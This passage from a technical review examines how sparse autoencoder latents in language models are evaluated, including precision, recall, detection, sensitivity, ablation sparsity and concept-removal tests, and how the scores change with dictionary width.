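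A flaw in the latent can also cause low precision. In the invented sample used earlier, the latent fired on 18 of the 90 occurrences of "stop". Suppose 24 of the 90 were in "don't stop" or "can't stop", including all 18 on which the latent fired. Narrowing the description to those two phrases raises its precision from 0.20 to 18/24, or 0.75, and leaves its recall at 0.90. The latent didn't fire on the other six. The description may still be too broad, perhaps because the latent fires only on encouragement, or the description may be right and the latent may fail to fire on some cases that fit it. Precision alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

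### Explanations made of word patterns

To measure precision, researchers need to find text where a description applies, which may be rare. Having a large language model check enough text for thousands of latents would have taken too much computation for Gao and colleagues. They instead improved a less computationally demanding method from *Neuron to Graph* (N2G, 2023), designed for language model neurons. N2G explains a unit with short word patterns, some with wildcards that match any token.

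Gao and colleagues build the patterns from up to 16 randomly chosen firings of a latent:

- They cut tokens from the start of each text until they have the shortest ending on which the latent still fires at half its original strength or more.
- They replace each remaining token with a meaningless padding token. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard.
- They add padding at the start to check whether the latent depends on the pattern's position in the text.

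The "stop" latent does not fire on "stop" alone, so the shortest ending would be "don't stop" or "can't stop", which avoids the overly broad description. The method measures recall on another 16 firings, and precision as the share of the patterns' matches on which the latent fires.

On GPT-2 small, the average latent became easier to explain in this way as the number of latents (n) increased and the number active per token (k) decreased. Individual latents varied widely. The patterns for one latent had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while those for another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

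SAEs with n = 2,048 and k = 512 were an exception, because their latents were easy to explain despite the small n and large k. Many of these latents fire on a large share of tokens. If a latent fires on 90% of tokens, a wildcard that matches every token has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, but it gives no information about what the latent represents.

Feature splitting would produce this improvement with n. If a latent fires equally often on 200 city names, 16 firings can supply patterns for at most 16 of those names, so recall is at most 8%. If a wider SAE has a latent for only one city, a single pattern can cover all its firings. The single-city latent then scores much better, even if the general one was just as meaningful.

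N2G can also overlook cases that a general latent misses. If the city latent never fires on "Paris", no pattern built from its firings will contain "Paris", so this gap does not lower precision. A missed case lowers precision only when a pattern matches the text in which it occurs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that N2G can describe only very simple patterns. It also worked better in earlier layers of GPT-2, while probing for known concepts worked better in later ones.

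The SAE's activation function also affects precision and recall. With the same n and a similar L0, explanations of TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall of explanations of ReLU latents, while their precision was at most 10% lower. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK removes many weak, spurious activations. Comparing widths could therefore be misleading if the SAEs also have different activation functions.

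### Replacing latents with their explanations

Precision and recall count weak and strong firings equally, and averages over latents count rare and common latents equally. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested how well GPT-2 predicts text when explanations replace the latents. They used the N2G patterns to predict each latent's value, passed the predictions through the SAE's decoder, and put the result back into the model.

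If a is a latent's true value and s is the value predicted from its patterns, they multiply s by

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

The constant c minimises the average of (a − cs)². It shrinks predictions that are often wrong. For example, if s is always 0 or 1, and the latent's value is 4 on half of the tokens where s is 1 and 0 on the other half of those tokens, then c is 2.

GPT-2's loss was lower with larger n and smaller k, so explanations of wider and sparser SAEs preserved more of the information it uses to predict text. They also preserved more than a baseline that accounts only for pairs of adjacent words. This is stronger evidence for width than the average precision and recall, because having many rare latents that are easy to describe is not enough to achieve a low loss. The explanations must also cover the latents that contribute most to the model's predictions.

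But the test scores the dictionary as a whole. If a city latent misses Paris and a separate Paris latent supplies the missing information, the model may perform just as well. Someone using the city latent to find every mention of a city would still miss the mentions of Paris.

### Automated interpretability scores

N2G can only describe a latent with word patterns, but a language model can use ordinary English. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) adapted a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. They gave GPT-4 five text fragments on which a latent fired strongly and asked it to describe the latent. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's value on every token of ten other fragments, five on which the latent fired strongly and five chosen at random. Each description's score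 was the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

On Pythia-70M, these scores were about the same for dictionaries of different sizes, including ones with fewer latents than the activation has dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues saw this as an argument for larger dictionaries, which explained more of the activation with latents that were just as interpretable. Their largest dictionaries had eight times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, or 4,096 for Pythia-70M, which is about the width of the narrowest dictionaries in SAEBench.

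Gao and colleagues also computed explanation scores for 400 random latents in each of their GPT-2 SAEs and found it hard to identify any trend. The main difference in scores was between SAEs with large k whose latents fire on many tokens and the other SAEs.

Later work mostly uses a simpler test called detection, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). A language model reads a description and judges whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage, but does not have to say on which token. Because the test includes passages on which the latent does not fire, it can in principle measure both precision and recall. It is also easier to pass, because a description can score well if it identifies the right kind of passage but the wrong word.

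Karvonen and colleagues use a version of this test in SAEBench. For each of 1,000 latents that are not dead, GPT-4o-mini writes a description from texts that mark the tokens on which the latent fires. The same model then uses the description to predict whether the latent fires in each of 14 new sequences, shown in random order. Ten are random, two contain the latent's strongest firings, and two are drawn with a probability that rises with how strongly the latent fires. The score is the share of correct predictions.

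If the latent is inactive on all ten random sequences, a judge that always answers "inactive" scores 10 out of 14, or 71%. A judge that also recognises all four active sequences scores 100%. Most of the meaningful variation in scores therefore falls between 71% and 100%, and each mistake lowers the latent's score by about 7 percentage points.

The average score rose from 4k to 65k latents in all seven architectures. It also rose consistently in Gemma Scope SAEs from 16k to a million latents, at several layers of both Gemma 2 models. A lower L0 often raised the score too. But a high score is only weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features, because SAEs trained on a model with random weights scored only slightly lower.

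Results on the detection test therefore improve fairly consistently with width, whereas the earlier scores were flat or unclear. The tests differ too much to establish whether the wider range of dictionaries or the change of method explains the difference.

### Why missed cases rarely lower the score

The SAEBench test gives few chances to detect when a latent fails to fire on text that matches its description. The latent fires on all four of the chosen active sequences, so a missed case can appear only among the ten random sequences, most of which have nothing to do with the description.

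Suppose a latent has an accurate description but fires on only half of the sequences to which the description applies. If the judge follows the description and the random sequences come from ordinary text, the expected effect is:

| Share of sequences to which the description applies | Chance that the test includes a missed case | Average loss of score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 3.6 points |
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.36 points |
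| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.04 points |

For the rarest concept, a latent that misses half its cases would score an average of 99.96% if the judge made no other mistakes. Testing more latents would not make the misses easier to detect, because the drop in score would stay just as small. The test would need to include inactive sequences that fit the description.

This limitation matters more in wider SAEs. At an L0 of 80, the average latent fires on about 2% of tokens in an SAE with 4,096 latents and 0.12% in one with 65,536. As latents become more specific, random sequences are less likely to include either missed cases or borderline cases that might confuse the judge. Some of the rise in the score may therefore come from an easier test, though no one seems to have measured how much.

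Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a related problem with tests that check only whether a latent fired. They imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set would probably contain neither, so a judge could get a perfect score by always predicting that the latent is inactive. A description that mentioned only Socrates would then score as well as a complete one. SAEBench avoids a test set with no firings by adding four active sequences, but all four could be about Socrates if the latent fires more strongly on that topic.

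Their alternative is a ranking test. They sort texts into low, medium and high groups by how strongly the latent activates, then show a language model one text from each group and ask it to put the three in order using only the latent's description. Random guessing succeeds one time in six, whether the latent is common or rare.

Zhang and Wang tested this on 80 artificial features by comparing each correct description with one that swapped the medium and high cases. The correct description scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features, but on tests of whether the latent fired, it scored higher for at most 22. The ranking test measures strength much better, but its low examples need not resemble the description, so it can still fail to detect missed cases. The study's main comparisons are between latents with larger and smaller shares of the total activation, not between widths.

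Overly broad descriptions are still common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an informal check on descriptions of some Gemma Scope latents. Language models turned each description into a regular expression, a search pattern that can be run on any amount of text. About half of the descriptions matched their latents almost perfectly, with an F1 of at least 0.995. The other half had high recall but lower precision, to varying degrees. The paper suggests adding "hard negatives", texts that resemble a latent's examples but do not activate it. A description like "stop" would score lower on such texts, but gaps in the latent itself would lower the same score, so researchers would still have to work out whether the description or the latent was at fault.

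### Testing latents on new text

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by testing latents without their descriptions. Tian, Tian and Hu ask a language model to write new texts similar to those that activate a latent, then check whether the latent fires on them. If a latent for watermelons fires on a recipe and a news story about watermelons, it should also fire on a new sentence about a watermelon-eating contest.

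For each latent, Tian and colleagues collect 15 examples from 2 million tokens of text. Ten contain its strongest firings, and the other five are sampled so that stronger firings are more likely to be chosen. Each example includes ten tokens on either side of the token on which the latent fired. GPT-4.1-mini reads the examples and writes ten new texts that keep what the examples have in common and vary the rest. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which the latent fires.

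In early trials, adding an automatically generated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues think some descriptions were too general, the same fault as in the "stop" example.

One comparison of sensitivity with other measures used a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents and an L0 of 107. Of 10,000 latents sampled, 2,061 passed the filters described below. Sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with the automated interpretability score and almost not at all with how often the latent fires. Among the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent is sensitive, though most latents did well on both.

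Some latents with high sensitivity had low interpretability scores. Tian and colleagues inspected these latents, found that most seemed easy to interpret, and attributed the low scores to noise in the automated scoring. So the weak correlation between sensitivity and interpretability partly reflects measurement error and overstates how different the two properties are.

### Checking the generated texts

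A latent could score badly because the language model wrote unsuitable texts. To test this, Tian and colleagues showed human judges several real examples for a latent alongside one other text, without revealing where it came from. They used only latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, since people can judge those most easily. Of the 102 texts judged, 62 were generated texts on which the latent had failed to fire, 24 were real examples, and 16 were texts generated for unrelated latents.

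The judges called 79% of the 62 failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, and only one unrelated. By comparison, they called 83% of the real examples indistinguishable. They also rated all 16 texts written for other latents as unrelated or only weakly related, so they were not approving everything. The sample is small, and one of the study's authors helped with the ratings, but the results make it unlikely that bad texts explain most of the failures.

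The generated texts also were not copies of the real examples. A generated text shared a run of at least five tokens with a real example in 3.1% of comparisons, slightly less than the 3.7% of comparisons between two real examples. If the language model had kept repeating one familiar phrase, a latent that responds only to that phrase would have looked sensitive.

Short lead-ins are a smaller problem. In about 30% of the generated texts, at most five tokens came before the one that should have activated the latent, and these texts failed more often. Three of the eight latents with good interpretability scores and zero sensitivity may have failed because their texts began with the relevant words. A person reading the whole text could see the resemblance, but the model processes each token using only what comes before it.

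### Sensitivity at different widths

Tian and colleagues measured average sensitivity in 29 Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with L0 values from about 20 to 200. Average sensitivity ranged from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65k latents and from 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The average latent therefore failed to fire on 6% to 8% of the new texts in the narrower SAEs and 13% to 15% in the wider ones, about twice as often. At a fixed width, SAEs with a higher L0 had slightly higher sensitivity.

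Latents in a wider SAE usually fire less often, and rarer latents might be less sensitive at any width. To control for this, Tian and colleagues weighted the latents so that every SAE had the same distribution of firing frequencies. Sensitivity still fell as width grew. So, at least among latents that fire often enough to test, the greater share of rare latents in wider SAEs does not fully explain the decline.

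They also tested the SAEBench collection, choosing SAEs with an L0 as close as possible to 80. Sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs for all seven architectures, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to preserve general latents in a wide dictionary. The decline seems to be small. On Gemma-2-2B, the average over architectures was 0.984 at 4k latents and 0.982 at 16k. At 65k, the averages for individual architectures ranged from 0.978 to 0.986, but these combine several L0 values, so they are not exactly comparable.

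These scores are well above the 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with the same number of latents, from the same layer of the same model. The two sets of SAEs were trained differently, and Tian and colleagues took the example texts from different collections. Such differences can evidently change sensitivity more than a sixteenfold increase in width did within SAEBench. The trend within Gemma Scope is therefore more informative than comparing absolute scores across sets of SAEs.

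### The latents left out

The sensitivity scores cover only some of the latents in each dictionary. Tian and colleagues exclude latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens. They also exclude latents that fail to fire on more than 10% of their examples after shortening. Without this second filter, a latent that depends on a distant earlier sentence could seem insensitive just because the shortened examples left that sentence out.

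In Gemma Scope SAEs, filtering removed more latents at every step up in width:

| Width | Latents removed |
|---|---|
| 65k | 51% |
| 131k | 59% |
| 262k | 67% |
| 524k | 73% |
| 1M | 79% |

The average sensitivities of about 0.93 at 65k latents and 0.86 at a million cover half of the latents in the narrower dictionaries but only a fifth of those in the wider ones. If the missing latents could have any sensitivity from 0 to 1, the average for a whole dictionary could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.97 at 65k latents and from 0.18 to 0.97 at a million. These data alone therefore do not show that the dictionary as a whole becomes less sensitive as width increases.

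Two findings make it less likely that the filter created the trend. The decline in Gemma Scope persisted when Tian and colleagues changed the 90% cut-off, and the decline in SAEBench was much larger before filtering. The unfiltered average on Gemma-2-2B fell from 0.918 at 4k to 0.875 at 16k, and the mean of the architectures' averages at 65k was about 0.83. But the unfiltered figures include latents that do not fire on their own shortened examples, so they reflect missing context as well as poor sensitivity.

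In Pythia-160M, this mixture produced a misleading dip in average sensitivity at the middle width. Before filtering, the average was 0.908 at 4k latents, 0.569 at 16k and about 0.83 at 65k. After filtering, it was about 0.98 at all three widths. The dip came almost entirely from latents that failed on their own excerpts, so it is not good evidence that width has a non-monotonic effect.

### Width or the number of active latents?

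In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute a similar decline to k instead of width. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 and tested whether latents that fire on a text also fire on a paraphrase of it. When they raised n from 3,072 to 12,288 and increased k with it, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for the rarest group of latents. For latents that fire on at least half of all activations, it fell only from 0.998 to 0.956.

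They then trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k, using three random seeds for each. The averages for the rare latents were:

| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |
| k = 32, 64 or 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |

Sensitivity is highest at the middle width, but it varies by only 1.9 points across widths, about the size of the uncertainty in the study's individual averages. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 points.

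Huang and colleagues trace the effect of k to the cut-off between the latents that TopK keeps and those it discards. With k = 128, the last latent kept and the first one discarded often had nearly equal scores, so a slight change in wording could swap them. The gap was below 0.01 on 54% of texts, compared with 10% at k = 32. The active latents closest to the cut-off stopped firing on 94% of paraphrases, while those farthest above it stopped firing on 0.6%. Training the SAE to keep the same latents above the cut-off for a text and its paraphrase raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.8 points with little effect on reconstruction.

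This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity depends on width and rises with L0. Part of the explanation may be that Gemma Scope SAEs are JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own threshold and the number of active latents is not fixed. That cannot fully explain it, because sensitivity also tended to rise with L0 across the SAEBench architectures, which include TopK.

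The studies also tested different latents and different ranges of width. Huang and colleagues' rare group fires on 0.5% to 5% of activations. Tian and colleagues include latents that fire about once in 130,000 tokens, so their wide SAEs contain many latents far rarer than any in that group. The widest GPT-2 SAE has less than a fifth as many latents as the narrowest Gemma Scope SAE tested. Width could have little effect below 12,288 latents and a larger effect above 65,000.

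The studies also use different kinds of new text. A paraphrase may replace the word that a latent represents, in which case the latent should not fire. Tian and colleagues instead asked for texts that keep whatever the examples share, including particular words. Together, the studies support the claim that sensitivity declines with width in large JumpReLU SAEs, but not that wider dictionaries have less sensitive latents at every size and k.

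### Better descriptions of less complete latents

Automated interpretability scores and sensitivity can move in opposite directions because they depend on different texts. The interpretability score is high if a description fits the texts on which the latent fires and rarely fits random texts. Sensitivity is high only if the latent also fires on new texts similar to those it already fires on.

Suppose a narrow SAE has a fruit latent that fires on 95% of new texts about fruit. Its description is slightly vague, and the judge gets 13 of 14 sequences right, a score of 93%. A wider SAE splits mentions of watermelon evenly between two latents, with no pattern that a reader can see. The description "watermelon" fits both latents' examples perfectly. If watermelons appear in 0.1% of sequences, each latent has an expected score of 99.96%, as in the earlier table, but a sensitivity of only 50%. The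 wider SAE's latents are easier to describe, but they miss more of the texts that fit their descriptions.

Splitting a latent into more specific ones need not reduce sensitivity if readers can see the difference between them. If one latent fires on watermelon recipes and the other on watermelon farming, the language model will write new recipes for the first and new farming texts for the second, and both can score 100%. Sensitivity falls when a latent fires on only some of the texts that share what its examples seem to have in common. Feature absorption can cause this, as with the first-letter latents that were more precise but missed more words in a wider TopK SAE.

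Few recent studies report precision and recall separately at several widths, and the sweep by Gao and colleagues still appears to be the broadest for explanations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score latents against known artificial features and reproduce the trade-off between precision and recall as L0 changes, but at a single width. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) varies width on artificial data, but it compares sets of latents instead of testing descriptions. It records which latents fire on each of two features alone, then checks which fire when the features occur together. Precision stayed close to one because few unexpected latents fired, but recall was lower because some expected latents stopped firing.

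In that experiment, recall was higher with 50 or 100 true features than with 10, especially in the wider SAEs. According to the study, hedging may cause the losses when an SAE has too few latents. Narrow SAEs can therefore miss cases too, and the decline in Gemma Scope may not extend to SAEs much narrower than 65k latents, the smallest width tested.

Even when no single latent in a wide SAE covers a concept, several together may. In the watermelon example, the two latents together fire on every mention. Tian and colleagues suggest applying their method to such groups. If a group fired on nearly all the new texts, the wide SAE would still cover the concept, but researchers would have to find every latent in the group before relying on it.

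## Effects of removing latents

Probing accuracy, automated interpretability scores and sensitivity depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, so they don't measure whether the latent's decoder direction is right. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* demonstrates this by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents. Every latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The SAE's probing accuracy with five latents stayed at 0.86 and its automated interpretability score at 0.79, but its scores on two tests that involve removing latents fell to about zero.

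After ablating a latent, researchers can measure how the model's predictions change or check whether a concept has disappeared from the activation. In a wider SAE, removing a single latent seems to have a narrower effect on predictions, but removing a whole concept seems to be harder.

### Ablation sparsity

Gao and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a language model's computations are sparse, so a natural feature should affect only a small part of the output. To test this on GPT-2 small, they ablate one latent on a token by setting it to zero, then run the rest of the model. At each position in the text, the model produces a logit for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. Gao and colleagues record how much every logit changes at 16 positions, none before the token where they ablated the latent. This gives about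 804,000 numbers for each ablation.

Adding the same amount to every logit at a position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they subtract the median change at each position. For example, if the logit for "Paris" falls by 5 and all the others fall by 2, the only change that remains is a fall of 3 for "Paris". They then calculate

$$\left(\frac{L_1}{L_2}\right)^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_i |\Delta_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$$

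where Δᵢ is the change that remains in entry i. The result is an effective number of affected entries. If m entries change by the same amount c and the rest do not change, it is (mc)²/(mc²), which equals m. If one entry changes by 3 and another by 1, it is (3 + 1)²/(9 + 1), or 1.6, because the smaller change counts as only part of an entry. Dividing by the total number of entries gives a fraction, and a lower fraction means a narrower effect.

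For latents in their GPT-2 SAEs, this fraction was 10% to 14%. When they ablated single numbers in the residual stream, it was 60%, close to the 64% (2/π) expected from random changes. Latents therefore have much narrower effects than single residual stream numbers. Even so, 10% to 14% is equivalent to changing 5,000 to 7,000 logits equally at every position.

Some of that breadth may come from tiny changes that hardly matter. Suppose one logit changes by 10 and 50,000 others change by 0.01 each. The effective number is (10 + 500)²/(100 + 5), or about 2,500, even though the ablation noticeably affects only one word. The measure also doesn't reflect the overall size of the effect. Doubling every change leaves the ratio the same, so a latent that barely influences the model can score as well as one that controls its answer.

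Ablation effects generally became narrower as Gao and colleagues increased the number of latents, n. They also became narrower as k increased, until the trend reversed at k = 512.

A latent's effect can be narrow because the latent covers only part of a concept. If one latent raises the logits of all seven days of the week equally, ablating it changes seven logits, while ablating a separate latent for Monday changes only one. The Monday latent scores seven times better on narrowness, but removing it leaves the other six days unaffected.

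### Spurious correlation removal

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) introduced spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), two tests that measure SAE quality by removing concepts. SAEBench includes both. SCR automates SHIFT, a method in which a person looks through a biased classifier's latents and removes the ones that should not affect its predictions.

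One version of the test uses short biographies of professors and nurses:

1. Researchers train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in these texts, so the classifier learns to use both.
2. They train a second classifier to predict gender and rank the SAE's latents by how much each contributes to it.
3. They set the top N latents to zero. They also add the SAE's original reconstruction error back to the result, so that only the removed latents make a difference.
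4. They test the profession classifier on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.

The score is

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on the balanced set before the ablation, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. Suppose the biased classifier is right 65% of the time, rising to 77% after the ablation, while the unbiased one reaches 95%. The ablation has closed 12 points of a 30-point gap, so the score is 0.40. If the removed latents also carry information about profession, accuracy can fall, which makes the score negative.

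To score well, an SAE needs a small group of latents that contains most of the information about gender and little about profession. Karvonen and colleagues chose to set latents to zero because this makes the test demanding. One gender latent pushed far enough in the opposite direction could outweigh all the others, but setting it to zero leaves the others unchanged.

The experiments use four pairs of professions, with gender as the unwanted signal, and four pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, with sentiment as the unwanted signal. The results therefore depend on how an SAE represents just two broad concepts.

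### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR requires texts with two sets of labels. TPP needs only one set, such as a list of professions. Karvonen and colleagues use biographies from five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and reviews from five product categories. They train a probe to recognise each class, find the N latents that contribute most to one of the probes, and set those latents to zero. If the latents are specific to that class, its own probe should become much less accurate while the others barely change:

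$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

Here A_j is the accuracy of the probe for class j, and A_{i,j} is that probe's accuracy after removing the latents for class i. If removing the attorney latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 20 points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 2 points, the score for attorneys is 0.18.

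SCR and TPP are quick to compute because they don't require running the rest of the language model. They show whether a linear classifier can still detect a concept in the activation, but not whether the model would behave differently without that concept.

### RAVEL

The RAVEL test (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) does run the model. It involves changing one fact about something without disturbing the others, for example making the model treat Paris as a city in Japan while it still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". SAEBench applies it to the country, continent and language of cities, and to the birth country, field and gender of Nobel laureates. The steps for Paris are as follows:

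1. Researchers run the model on prompts that mention Paris and Tokyo, and encode the last token of each name with the SAE.
2. They train a mask that selects the latents to transfer. Training rewards the mask for changing the country and for leaving the other attributes alone.
3. They replace Paris's values for the selected latents with Tokyo's, decode the result and put it back into the model.
4. They check how the model completes prompts about Paris's country and its language.

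The cause score measures how often the targeted attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score measures how often the other attributes stay the same. The disentanglement score is the average of the two. A Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents had a cause score of 0.68 and an isolation score of 0.74, giving a disentanglement score of 0.71. As an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues trained an intervention with more adjustable parameters, which scored 0.87. The 16,000-latent SAE with shuffled decoder directions scored 0.29.

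SCR and TPP remove a fixed number of latents, but RAVEL's mask can select as many as the task needs. RAVEL also replaces the selected latents' values instead of setting them to zero, and changing a few important latents can be enough to change the model's answer. Splitting a concept among many latents should therefore lower RAVEL scores less than SCR scores.

### Scores at different widths

For their main results, Karvonen and colleagues removed 20 latents, which they considered a practical number for a person to inspect. As width grew from 4k to 65k latents, average SCR across SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200 fell for most architectures but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. In Gemma Scope SAEs with 16k to 1M latents, both SCR and TPP fell as width grew.

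*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two of these widths. The team trained new SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with largely the same settings as SAEBench. The SAEs in this table were each trained on 500 million tokens, and the SCR and TPP scores are for removing 20 latents.

| SAE | L0 | SCR, 16k | SCR, 65k | TPP, 16k | TPP, 65k | RAVEL, 16k | RAVEL, 65k |
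|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 80 | 0.354 | 0.261 | 0.039 | 0.019 | 0.573 | 0.584 |
| BatchTopK | 160 | 0.328 | 0.202 | 0.087 | 0.060 | 0.619 | 0.619 |
| JumpReLU | 80 | 0.325 | 0.255 | 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.572 | 0.582 |
| JumpReLU | 160 | 0.325 | 0.231 | 0.108 | 0.053 | 0.604 | 0.630 |

SCR fell by between 22% and 38% in these four comparisons. It fell in ReLU SAEs too. Their L0 values differed between widths, but the best of six ReLU SAEs with 65k latents scored 0.184, while the worst of six with 16k scored 0.207. (Ghosh and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs also did worse at 65k, by smaller percentages.)

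The falls in SCR are much larger than the noise between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a single Gemma Scope SAE. For TPP, the standard deviation was about 0.02, nearly as large as most of the falls in the table, so only their consistent direction suggests a real effect. Both trends also depend on tests that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* judges too unreliable for comparing SAEs.

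TPP depends more on L0 than on width. Doubling L0 from 80 to 160 more than doubled the score in every case. A 65k SAE with an L0 of 160 scored higher than a 16k SAE of the same architecture with an L0 of 80. If the wider SAEs in a comparison also have a higher L0, TPP could appear to improve with width.

RAVEL scores stayed the same for one pair and rose slightly for the other three, against the downward trend. The rise was clearer in the ReLU SAEs, where one with 65k latents and an L0 of 107 scored 0.573, compared with 0.521 for one with 16k latents and an L0 of 163. The wider of the two Gemma Scope SAEs from this layer also scored slightly higher, at 0.706 compared with 0.696. This fits the idea that a concept spreads over more latents in a wider SAE but remains separable from other concepts when the test can use all of those latents.

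### More training and the fall in SCR

In Ghosh and colleagues' results, SCR scores fell much more for wider SAEs than for narrower ones during training, which suggests that a lack of training data doesn't explain why wide SAEs do worse. After 5 million tokens, their BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 had almost equal scores, 0.345 at 16k latents and 0.337 at 65k. After 500 million tokens, the narrower SAE scored 0.328 and the wider one 0.202. Of the JumpReLU SAEs with the same L0, the wider one started ahead, 0.379 to 0.344, and finished behind, 0.231 to 0.325.

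The disadvantage of the wider SAEs appeared during training, as we would expect if their latents began as rough, general detectors and gradually specialised. However, SCR sometimes falls with training in 16k SAEs too, so part of the drop may reflect a fault in the test.

Absorption alone does not explain the pattern well. In the BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 80, the first-letter absorption score rose from 0.09 at 16k latents to 0.25 at 65k. With an L0 of 160, it rose only from 0.03 to 0.08, but SCR fell more than it did with an L0 of 80. The same was true of JumpReLU SAEs. These figures make splitting a more likely main cause than absorption, although first letters may be a poor guide to how an SAE represents gender and sentiment.

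### Is the same number of latents a fair comparison?

Twenty latents are 0.49% of a dictionary with 4,096 latents and only 0.03% of one with 65,536. Wider SAEs could therefore score lower on SCR just because the test removes a smaller part of them. Karvonen and colleagues considered this objection and repeated the comparison between 16k and 65k latents while removing 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 500. They report that SCR still generally fell with width in architectures without Matryoshka's nested structure, though the ReLU SAEs were an exception and improved. (The ReLU SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained did not improve.)

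Removing the same number of latents from both SAEs, whether 20 or 100, removes a smaller share of the 65k SAE's latents than of the 16k SAE's. To remove equal shares, researchers would have to take four times as many latents from the 65k SAE. Scores for two Gemma Scope SAEs in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, each averaged over five runs, allow a rough comparison of this kind.

| Latents removed | SCR, 16k | SCR, 65k | TPP, 16k | TPP, 65k |
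|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 | 0.138 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.220 | 0.157 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.400 | 0.345 |

The wider SAE has a lower SCR score when the same number of latents, up to 50, is removed from each SAE. This disadvantage mostly disappears when the same share is removed. Removing 5 of 16k latents gives an SCR score of 0.215, while removing 20 of 65k gives 0.263. The wider SAE's TPP score is also lower at equal numbers, but it is higher at equal shares, with 0.045 for 20 of 65k compared with 0.022 for 5 of 16k. At larger shares, the two SAEs have similar SCR scores. Removing 100 latents from the wider one gives 0.364, and removing 25 from the narrower one would probably give between 0.363 and 0.410.

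The objection is therefore largely correct about this pair, and repeating the test with larger numbers does not answer it. But it does not show that the wider SAE isolates concepts equally well. If each latent of a narrow SAE splits into four in a wide one, removing a concept takes four times as many latents but the same share of the dictionary, so splitting would also produce equal scores at equal shares.

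Which comparison is more useful depends on the purpose. The wider SAE is worse for a person who has to read and judge every latent before removing it, because reviewing 80 latents takes far more work than reviewing 20. An automatic procedure can remove 80 with little extra effort.

The wider SAE's maximum SCR score may also be slightly lower. Its best measured score is 0.364, with 100 latents removed, compared with 0.410 for the narrower SAE, with 50 removed. Removing more latents than this lowers each SAE's score, presumably because some of them carry information that the classifier needs. If the concepts had split cleanly, removing enough latents should have brought the wider SAE to the same maximum as the narrower one. However, the wider SAE's true maximum could lie between two of the tested numbers of latents, and this is only one pair of SAEs.

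### How splitting could produce both trends

Splitting can narrow the effects of single latents while making concepts harder to remove. Suppose a model's representation of female gender raises the logits of 40 words equally, including "she", "her" and "actress". A narrow SAE has one latent for all 40 words, while a wide SAE has 40 latents, each of which raises the logit of one word and carries an equal share of the information about gender.

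| | Narrow SAE | Wide SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Entries changed by removing one latent | 40 | 1 |
| Gender information removed with 5 latents | 100% | 12.5% |
| Gender information removed with 20 latents | 100% | 50% |
| Gender information removed with 40 latents | 100% | 100% |

The two SAEs contain the same information, but the wide one scores 40 times better on ablation sparsity. It scores worse on SCR unless the test removes all 40 latents. The two SAEs could score equally on RAVEL, because its mask can select all 40.

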